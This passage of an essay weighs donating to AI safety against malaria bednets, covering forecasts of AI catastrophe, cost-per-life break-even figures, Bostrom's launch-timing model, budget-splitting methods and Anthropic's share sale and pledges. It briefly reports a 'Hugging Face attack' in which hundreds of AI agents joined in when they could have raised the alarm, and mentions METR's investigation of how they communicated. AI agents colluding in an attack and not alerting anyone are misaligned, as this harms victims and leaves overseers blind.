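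The panel's estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert puts the chance of the 10 per cent catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. So someone who stops doubting that AI will improve quickly has some reason to reconsider their doubts about its danger. Some panel members thought a smaller disaster would prompt governments to act before the toll got so high.

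The panel answered before the Hugging Face attack. In September, the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, whose median estimates were 6 per cent by 2050 (with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 per cent) and 12.3 per cent by 2100. The difference from the experts' estimates can't be attributed to the attack, since the forecasters were different too. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

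### Are the probabilities worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In a 2025 essay of the same name for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which changed the world, rather than as a separate species.

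An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For an asteroid, scientists can also use well-tested physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no comparable records and no established theory. They sometimes look to animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage can make it look like the result of a tested method.

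They are right that nobody should treat 5 per cent as a measurement. But the same lack of evidence counts against the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and against treating the risk as zero. Their argument is also about governments, which have to justify costly restrictions to citizens who disagree. They accept that such forecasts may help private decision makers, and Ruth is one. She can give away her own money without showing anyone a validated model, though she may want one for her own sake.

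### Someone else may fix the problem

A donor can believe that AI is dangerous and still expect others to deal with it. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a popular version of this view, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It relies on people having chances to step in before an AI becomes too powerful to stop.

The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, offers a different reason for confidence. He thinks the greatest risk is that a few people will control AI, and he wants many competing systems to be widely available. Broad access would help people who run websites and infrastructure find and fix their own weaknesses, and developers could use their AIs to check one another's. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. So his confidence depends partly on doubting that danger, and he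 can't use it to reassure someone who no longer doubts it.

The Hugging Face attack is awkward for his proposal, because hundreds of agents joined in when they could have raised the alarm. But it wasn't a fair test, because all the agents belonged to one company and nobody had asked them to police one another. Models from rival developers might do better.

Governments and companies have started to act. Anthropic voluntarily held back its original Mythos model. Then, on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI company heads called for slower development after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

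None of this shows that they will act in time. The June order came after the models had been released. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds. A chief executive who asks his rivals to slow down presumably doubts that his company can solve the problem alone.

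Texas Public Radio reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded a political action committee that campaigns against candidates who want to regulate AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most AI firms their chips, has argued against a slowdown.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extinction argument, but their discussion of pandemics in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* supplies some of the best evidence against relying on governments. A 2019 report estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for $1 to $2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even COVID prompted only a fraction of the funding needed. Voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster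 than for preparing before it, so a cheap precaution can go unfunded for decades even when nobody seriously disputes the danger.

Ruth cares most about what would happen without her donation, just as GiveWell asks whether the Global Fund would have paid for the same nets. AI companies have good commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, so a grant for that may only replace money they would have spent anyway. They have much less reason to pay for research that might delay a launch, or for outsiders who publish embarrassing findings. If Ruth's main doubt is that others will fix the problem anyway, she should choose carefully which AI safety groups to fund, but she doesn't have a reason to reject them all.

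### A donor may never know whether she helped

In 2010, Karnofsky couldn't find a project that he believed would reduce the risk, and such projects are still hard to identify. If no catastrophe happens, a donor to AI safety won't be able to tell whether she prevented one, helped very slightly, or paid for work that made no difference.

A donor can check some of the steps between her gift and the result, such as whether researchers found a fault, whether a developer fixed it, and whether the fix still worked when someone tried to break it. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced facts that outsiders could use, including an account of how the agents had communicated, and a donor can judge whether work like that is competent.

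The last step, from better information to a lower risk of catastrophe, is still a guess, though some of the guesses come from people who know the subject. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine organisations carrying on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. They put only five above that level when asked to imagine organisations adopting pragmatic precautions against AI risks.

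The experts evidently think that feasible measures would help. But AI's dangerous capabilities and its use in weapons and cyberattacks, the two biggest worries for anyone concerned about extinction, were among the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. Counting the risks that fell below a threshold also exaggerates the change if several started only just above it. The experts placed most of the responsibility on AI developers, governments and other bodies that set rules and standards. A donor can rarely install precautions herself, so she has to fund work that persuades these organisations or gives them something they will use.

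Such evidence weakens the claim that nothing can be done about AI risk. But Ruth can't tell from it how much $5,500 would do, and someone who insists on knowing that before giving has a good reason to stay with bednets.

### Does a growing budget make the next dollar worth less?

Several arguments for AI safety date from when hardly anyone funded it. As budgets grow and people who became rich from AI start giving, ordinary donors may have less left to do.

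The formula that effective altruists use to compare causes gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose, as a made-up example, that annual spending on AI safety rises from $200 million to $800 million. An extra $1 million then increases spending by 0.125 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. If the problem is as large as before and a given percentage increase does as much good, the extra million does a quarter as much good as it used to.

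But donors may have learned that the problem is larger than they thought. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. If a donor used to expect slow progress and now expects rapid progress, her estimate of the risk is five times as large. With the budget only four times as large, her donation would be worth 25 per cent more than before. If her estimate had risen only from 2 per cent to the panel's overall estimate of 5 per cent, her donation would be worth about 38 per cent less.

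This calculation leaves out time. Rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, but it also gives researchers fewer years to find solutions and governments fewer years to adopt them. A grant to train students may produce results too late if dangerous systems arrive in 2029. But researchers now have more capable systems to study than they had in 2015, so the same amount of work may teach them more.

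The total budget also doesn't show what the money buys. If AI companies double their spending on making models obedient, a donor who funds the same research has less to add. But an independent group that investigates those companies may still be short of funds, and it can't take the companies' money without damaging its credibility. Malaria work has similar funding gaps despite its large international funders. Before concluding that the field has enough money, a donor should ask what a particular group would do with more and who else is likely to provide it.

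### The people who warn chose the subject

Many outsiders are bothered more by who studies and warns about AI risk than by any argument about machines. People who think AI will probably be harmless seldom make a career of studying its dangers, so most of those who do already believed in the danger when they started. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, questions the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI companies and then warn that AI threatens humanity.

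The 2023 study had this problem by design, because it was funded by Open Philanthropy, whose staff helped choose the worried participants. In the comments, one reader argued that the two sides weren't equally tempted to be wrong. If the worried participants are right, they may be among the most important people in history. A superforecaster who decided that the risk was 2 or 3 per cent would lose almost nothing, yet the sceptics stayed near one in a thousand after a median of 80 hours' work. The reader took this as strong evidence that the argument for AI risk isn't good enough.

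Another reader thought the structure of the debate explained some of the difference. A sceptic can point out that technology has never wiped out humanity, but anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why this time is different, which takes a longer argument. This is a fair account of why the worried side relies so much on theory, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

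People who warn about AI also have different motives. Some are executives who own large stakes in the companies building it, while Coxon gave up his job. Narayanan and Kapoor think people too often assume that the warnings must be either correct or a cynical trick, when they could be sincere and mistaken. Optimists have interests too, and people who sell AI chips would lose more from a slowdown than almost anyone else.

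So it helps to look at groups that were not selected for their fear of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists, and Narayanan himself advises it. The panel's estimate of 5 per cent is well below the worried group's 20 per cent, even though it covers disasters that humanity could recover from. This suggests that the worried group was unusually worried even among experts. But 5 per cent is far too high to dismiss as one movement's obsession.

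Ruth can't learn much from the 2022 forecasts about whose judgment to trust. The specialists predicted AI benchmark results better than the superforecasters did, but across all the questions settled by 2025, accuracy had almost no relationship with how high people thought the long-term risks were.

She could give the sceptics 90 per cent of the weight and the worried group 10 per cent. A simple average then puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 2.1 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which reduces the influence of the higher estimate, gives about 0.2 per cent. Both methods are respectable and their answers differ tenfold, but both answers are higher than the 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

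## The case for AI work that counts only people alive today

If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, a 0.2 per cent chance of one amounts to more than 16 million deaths on average. Ruth could arrive at 0.2 per cent even while giving most of the weight to the sceptics. Since the 16 million are all people alive today, she may have a reason to fund AI safety that doesn't depend on the far future.

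Alexander (2022) makes this argument in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cites a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. If those dates are roughly right, AI with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". He therefore thinks it is a mistake to begin by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

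A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the global poor too. A three-year-old who survives this year because of Ruth's bednets would die at 27 if it happened in 2050.

Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful people who look only a century ahead would nearly always support the same work. Karnofsky's case for AI work, which he repeats in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*, doesn't depend on huge numbers of future people either. But even if a problem deserves far more attention than it gets, funding work on it may not be the best use of Ruth's $5,500.

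### How far would the money have to cut the risk?

At $5,000 per life, which is close to what GiveWell's top charities achieve, $1 billion spent on global health saves 200,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by

200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.000024, or about 0.0024 percentage points.

That is roughly 1 in 41,000. The figure is higher if global health saves lives more cheaply, or if the AI money may achieve nothing. The table shows how many percentage points $1 billion would have to take off the risk in the cases where it does some good:

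| Cost per life in global health | AI money certain to help | 50% chance it achieves nothing | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0081 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| $5,000 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| $10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

The money might also do harm. If it has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 5 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the cut in risk required at $5,000 per life doubles from 0.024 to 0.049 points.

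Whether 0.0024 percentage points is a large reduction depends partly on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, spending $1 billion has to remove about an eightieth of it. If the risk is 2.1 per cent, Ruth's other average of the sceptics and the worried group, the spending has to remove only about one part in 860. Both averages were for existential catastrophe, which might leave many people alive, so the real targets are somewhat harder to meet.

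The main uncertainty is how much a dollar reduces the risk, which no trial can measure. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess was that $1 billion would lower it by 0.001 percentage points. If only people alive today count, that comes to about $12,200 per life saved, much more than with bednets. If the same money lowered the risk by 0.1 points, the top of the range that researchers typically give for effective projects, saving a life would cost about $122, which is less than with bednets. On present lives alone, the comparison could easily go either way.

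### Lifland's comparison

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland tested Alexander's claim with a rough calculation. He started from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years and the total risk was 10 per cent. On those assumptions, spending $3 billion would save 8 million people on average, at a cost of $375 per life, compared with his figure of $4,500 for global health.

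AI safety looks 12 times better, but Lifland didn't conclude that it is better, because he thought the estimates were so fragile that a gap of 10 or even 100 times still counted as roughly equal. He was also suspicious of how convenient it would be if the same cause ranked first whether or not future people mattered.

Another line of his table shows how much such estimates can vary. For pandemics, he entered $1,000 per life, although the paper he used implied about $104,000. He chose the lower figure because the estimate was described in the paper as conservative and because the work would also prevent smaller outbreaks. His range for existential risk work in general, $125 to $1,250, came from a proposal about what donors should be willing to pay. One commenter pointed out that this doesn't show that any project costs that little.

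Another commenter expected the first $1 billion spent on existential risk to do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as money given after tens of billions had been spent. If the $375 figure was right for the first $1 billion, later donors would pay $3,750 to $37,500 per life saved.

Moskovitz and Muehlhauser, who both had influence over large budgets, also had doubts. In a Twitter discussion that Lifland summarised, Moskovitz said that AI safety wasn't an obvious choice when it was "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people. Muehlhauser thought the projects available to fund would reduce AI risk much less than Lifland had assumed.

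The break-even also depends on age, because bednets save children, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If a saved child would live another 60 years and the average person has 40 left, counting years instead of lives raises the break-even from 0.0024 to about 0.0037 points. It rises further if the catastrophe is decades away, because many people alive now will have died of other causes by then.

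Smaller disasters shift the comparison back in favor of reducing risk. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would take 820 million lives, and work that made one less likely could be more cost-effective than bednets even if it didn't affect the risk of extinction. This strengthens the case for pandemic preparedness most. It also strengthens the case for AI safety, to the extent that research on preventing an AI takeover also helps prevent AI-assisted attacks.

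### Governments have a lower bar than Ruth

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's standard cost-benefit test to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent in the next decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

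They propose a package of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value a life by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, which makes the package worth $1.27 trillion. After a steep discount of 7 per cent a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

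The figure of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that, for all we know, could be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

Even if they are right, the package is poor value by Ruth's standards. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million people worldwide, at $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that values a life at $7 million, but $80,000 spent on Ruth's bednets would save about 16 people. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point cut more realistic, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life, still about three times what Ruth pays.

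AI safety might be better value than the rest of the package, since Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for it. To match bednets, AI safety would have to provide about 0.04 of the package's 0.1 points.

They offer longtermists this argument as one that voters could accept. They say that no democracy would keep imposing the extreme sacrifices that strong longtermism could demand, and they think a government that funded everything that passed the ordinary test would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that followed strong longtermism.

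### Waiting for safer AI costs lives too

If only people alive today count, there is also a case for building powerful AI faster. Matthew Barnett and others argue that AI could transform medicine, so people it might have saved will die during any delay.

Bostrom, who in 2003 urged people to put existential risk first, works through this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

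His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and at that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

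That result depends mostly on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, they would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. People also don't value each extra year equally. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and some of his later models allow for this.

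The choice isn't just between launching now and never launching, because waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, the model says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

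In the model, the best length of delay depends heavily on the death rate before superintelligence. If 1 in 40 people died each year, there would be 205 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. At that lower rate, the best choice in the model is to wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent, which takes about 11 years from a starting point of 20 per cent. That wait is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Still, the simple version of the model greatly overstates the harm of a short delay.

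In Bostrom's more complicated models, a short, well-timed pause is usually best. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly to that point and then perhaps waiting a few months or years before release. He also warns that a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more, and if only some countries took part, the work might move to less careful ones. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

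He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many supporters of global health do, would then favour a faster launch.

This assumes that the poor would get the new medicine. Children still die because they lack a $6 net or a $7 course of malaria medicine, so discovering a treatment doesn't guarantee that it reaches them. Bostrom sets aside which countries would benefit most, though he acknowledges that the leading one might gain more than others. If rich people got the treatments decades earlier, the poor would share the risk from the start but wait much longer to benefit.

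The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole exercise in *Full speed ahead!*, saying that most people would be appalled by the idea of risking everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and that Bostrom should have said so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll doesn't show how much risk they would accept in exchange for a cure for ageing, but it suggests that the majority consent Häggström wants doesn't exist in the United States.

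He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Bostrom does so deliberately. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't endorse a view that counted only existing people, though he thinks it could be part of a more complicated view. Ruth doesn't count only existing people either, since she cares about the child born in 2300. Leaving that child out is a useful way to test whether the case for AI safety depends on her, but it isn't a good guide to how fast to build something that might prevent her from being born.

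Bostrom's argument mainly challenges people who campaign for a long pause. It hardly affects a donor who funds AI safety research, because progress there lowers the risk at any launch date and may allow an earlier launch. Better tests also help, because in his models they let developers launch sooner when a system looks safe and hold back when it doesn't. Ruth could fund such work purely for the sake of people alive today and still oppose a moratorium.

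### What short timelines mean for development work

Short timelines weaken the case for some development projects much more than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses drug discovery as an example. If AI is about to speed up the search for new drugs dramatically, paying people to search without it has limited value, because their work will matter only until the AI arrives. The same could be true of other slow research aimed at poor countries, such as breeding better crops.

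The risk of human extinction similarly reduces the value of benefits that arrive late. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how people discount the future when they might die or humanity might go extinct. If the chance of extinction were 2 per cent a year, far higher than most experts expect, a benefit 20 years away would lose a third of its value. A bednet provides most of its benefit within two years and would lose about 4 per cent. Someone who feared AI that much would have reason to prefer bednets to schools, as well as to fund AI safety.

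The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives less reason to abandon slow projects. Its forecasts imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. Even if AGI made a school programme worthless, benefits due in 2050 would keep about 60 per cent of their expected value. Many programmes would still have some value after AGI, because an educated person may be better placed to use new technology. A clinic that can get malaria medicine to a remote village could also deliver new treatments developed with AI.

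A donor who expects AI to go well has a stronger reason to save lives now. If Bostrom is right about ageing, a child who dies of malaria next year may lose centuries of life. But everyone whom AI safety might protect could gain those centuries too, so the prospect of longer lives makes both causes more valuable and does little to change which is better.

A donor who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in ten years should see less value in saving a child's life, because the child would probably gain ten years instead of 60. Giving cash to a poor family or treating someone's pain looks better by comparison, since most of the benefit comes straight away.

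### Which argument persuades people?

In the EA Survey, people who believe in longtermism still tend to support AI work more. This suggests that the argument from present lives isn't enough for most effective altruists, perhaps because AI safety is clearly better than bednets only if future people count. But support for AI work has grown recently without a rise in belief in strong longtermism, so some people may now support it for the sake of people alive today.

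The evidence on the public is thin and doesn't clearly favour Alexander's approach. In the comments on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, MacAskill reports that Rethink Priorities tested messages on educated members of the public, who reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. None of the three most popular messages mentioned AI. One said that any one threat might be unlikely in a given year, but that the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing one were uncomfortably high. Another used the pandemic to argue for preparing for other threats to humanity's long-term future, and the third was about a good future for our children's grandchildren.

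The term "global catastrophic risk" did better than "existential risk". The researchers didn't test a message about AI, but when they asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten threats, AI came last. These results predate ChatGPT, and people who like a message may not act on it. To find out which argument works better for AI safety, researchers would need to show each one to a different group and compare how much money the groups gave.

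Even if telling people that AI may kill them worked best, it might not be honest. Lifland worries about telling potential recruits that they can put AI first without caring about future people, when the numbers don't clearly support that. He suggests starting with the near-term danger, then saying openly that the loss of future generations is part of the reason for prioritizing it so highly. Alexander replies that what remains of his own longtermism is the feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths.

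MacAskill also worried that people who took up the cause only for their own sake might decide that the risk from AI was small compared with what it could do for them, and push for faster development. He wrote that in 2022, more than three years before Bostrom published his calculation.

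## What joins the two causes: divided budgets, shared donors and common projects

A foundation with billions of dollars can fund both bednets and AI safety without settling which is the better use of money. The two causes also increasingly rely on the same donors, many of whom made their money from AI, and a few projects might serve both.

### Dividing a budget between outlooks

Open Philanthropy's answer was worldview diversification, which Karnofsky explained in 2016. It means splitting a budget among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks instead of giving it all to the one that looks best. One outlook might favour well-evidenced help for people alive today, another the far future, and a third the huge numbers of animals on factory farms. Karnofsky accepted that there was a case for choosing the most likely outlook and ignoring the rest.

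Karnofsky's main reason for not putting all the money into one cause was diminishing returns. A very large funder soon uses up the best opportunities in a single cause, and its last grants there may do less good than its first grants in a neglected one. He also appealed to fairness. If people with different outlooks had to agree on a budget before they knew who would control it, most would prefer a guaranteed share to a chance of getting all or nothing. And a funder that works in several causes learns about each of them, which helps if it later changes its mind, as Karnofsky had about AI.

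In 2018 he described how Open Philanthropy might divide its money among different outlooks. It would start with how plausible each outlook seemed, then give more to any outlook with unusually good opportunities by its own standards. He tentatively guessed that longtermist work would get at least half of the money and about a tenth would go to straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations.

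Critics can fairly call such shares arbitrary. Nobody can measure how plausible a moral outlook is, so a funder that settles on 50 per cent could almost as easily have settled on 30 or 70. The funder also chooses which outlooks to list. If it guarantees each one a minimum, a cause gets more money when the funder counts its supporters as two outlooks instead of one.

But putting every outlook on a single scale has a worse problem. Suppose Ruth is 99 per cent sure of an outlook that favours bednets, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that another is right, on which AI safety does 1,000 times as much good per dollar. If a dollar spent on bednets is worth 1, AI safety scores 10 (1 per cent of 1,000) and bednets score 0.99. All her money would go to AI safety, even though she thinks the outlook that favours it is almost certainly wrong. An arbitrary split at least prevents all the money from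 following whichever outlook has the highest estimate of the good a dollar can do.

Diminishing returns don't give Ruth a reason to split her donation, because $5,500 is far too little to use up the best opportunities in either cause. She could still split it out of fairness to both outlooks, or to keep learning about both, but Karnofsky's strongest argument for splitting applies to foundations.

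### A moral parliament

In 2009, Bostrom proposed a related idea that he had developed with Ord. Someone unsure which moral outlook is right imagines a parliament in which each outlook has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote on what she should do.

Suppose Ruth has $100 to give. She has 60 per cent credence in an outlook on which near-term good matters and 40 per cent in one on which long-term good matters. She can choose among the three charities from the earlier example, which here are bednets (10 units of near-term good), AI safety (10 units of long-term good) and air filters (7 units of each).

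Under simple majority voting, the 60 near-term delegates would win every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as though a motion with 60 per cent of the votes had only a 60 per cent chance of passing. A contest between the first two charities is then worth 6 units to the near-term delegates and 4 to the long-term ones. Both groups do better by agreeing on the air filters.

| How Ruth decides | Bednets | AI safety | Air filters | Near-term good | Long-term good |
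|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier outlook | $100 | $0 | $0 | 10 | 0 |
| Split by credence | $60 | $40 | $0 | 6 | 4 |
| Let the delegates bargain | $0 | $0 | $100 | 7 | 7 |

If the filters provided only 5 units of each, the near-term delegates would refuse, since the split already gives them 6.

The parliament is better than a fixed split at finding deals, but it needs the same credences, so it is also open to the charge of arbitrariness. Ruth also has to imagine how the bargaining would go, which is easy with three charities and made-up numbers but much harder with hundreds of real grants. Open Philanthropy's practice fell between the two methods, because an outlook with unusually good opportunities could receive more than its usual share.

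### Anthropic's flotation

The money to divide may soon grow enormously. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. An Associated Press report carried by KSL values this at $112 billion at the offer price. One per cent of that would be more than GiveWell expects to direct in 2026.

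The pledge isn't legally binding. In its filing with the US financial regulator, Anthropic describes the co-founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The co-founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

They aren't the only source. At the offer price, the figures that Canelakes gives come to roughly the following:

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who controls it |
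|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | The co-founders, who can change their minds |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | A company that Anthropic wholly owns |
| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $46 billion | Anthropic, which gives up to three shares for each one an employee pledges |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | Mostly the employees, who can choose the charities |

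The two figures for employees are based on an outside estimate. All four figures also change with the share price, which closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and $87.64 on the third. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, reports that the shares fell as low as $80.01 the next day. At that price, the co-founders' pledges were worth about $108 billion.

Little of this can reach charities at once. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first quarterly results. After that, they have to schedule sales in advance, often by at least 60 days. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the main restriction on staff ends by mid-May. The co-founders face the longest wait, which Gulf News'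 *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* puts at 365 days for most of their stock, though the timing of the company's results could shorten it.

Even a completed donation may not help anyone for years. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors claim a tax deduction now and choose the charity later. US law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum each year.

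It is also unclear how much will go to either cause. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the Public Benefit Fund. The company has separately promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. At least one co-founder plans to donate to a US government programme of savings accounts for children.

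### A billion dollars for GiveWell

Global health has already gained from the expectation of AI money. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state" and attributes it mainly to growing expectations of future giving. Coefficient Giving directed about the same amount to all causes combined in 2025, its biggest year until then, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

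A funder that expects other donors to arrive soon has a good reason to spend quickly. The newcomers will pay for the cheapest remaining ways to save lives, so a dollar will save fewer lives in a few years than it does now. If the cost of saving a life tripled, money held back would have to triple in value to save as many people.

GiveWell has had to grow quickly. It directed $427 million in 2025 and projects that its grants will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026). *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have both lowered the cost-effectiveness they require of a grant.

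Those lower standards explain the forecast that the cost of saving a child's life may rise from about $5,000 to $15,000. In 2023, GiveWell's standard was ten times the value of giving cash to very poor people, and GiveWell (2023) said a programme at six times that value might save a life for less than $15,000. Its standard is now six times its benchmark. If the cost rises in proportion as the standard falls, saving a life that costs $5,000 at ten times would cost about $8,300 at six times, so $15,000 looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

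The figure also applies to the last grants GiveWell makes, and the average cost per life should rise much less. If GiveWell spent $500 million at $5,000 per life and another $500 million at $15,000, it would save about 133,000 people at an average of $7,500 each. Although the second $500 million would save only a third as many people as the first, that is still about 33,000 people who would otherwise have died.

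A higher cost per life saved makes it easier for AI safety to match global health. At $15,000 per life, the reduction in extinction risk that $1 billion must achieve to break even falls from 0.0024 to about 0.0008 percentage points. But the same increase in donations could also fully fund the best AI safety projects, so the cost of saving a child is not enough to determine which cause has become the better choice.

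Ruth may still find cheap opportunities. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that calling a charity "full" after a large grant is a mistake. GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo was worth about 16 times its benchmark, and if the Against Malaria Foundation's next project came in at 12 times, that would still be double what GiveWell requires. The author runs a fund that competes for donors, and the post also cites GiveWell's lower standard as a reason to look elsewhere.

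Some effective altruists thought Coefficient Giving's grant was a mistake. Dalva argues in *Eric Dalva’s quick takes* that, for a wide range of beliefs about AI, biosecurity and other subjects, money would do much more good over ten years in those areas than in global health. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion to give away, partly because of its expected Anthropic money, so the grant may not have taken any money from AI safety.

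The reply is reasonable if good AI safety projects are scarcer than money. If they aren't, every dollar for malaria could still go to AI safety instead, however rich the donor is. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) suggests that global health may also be short of projects, since a big question for the coming years is whether there will be enough concrete plans to fund and leaders to carry them out. A charity that hires hundreds of people during a one-off surge in funding will also need money to pay them afterwards.

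### Does AI money reconcile the causes?

Some people hope that AI wealth will make much of the old dispute unnecessary. When money was scarce, funding one cause often meant refusing the other, but a fortune made from AI can now pay for bednets, research into AI's dangers and animal charities. Singer told the Associated Press that this was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty.

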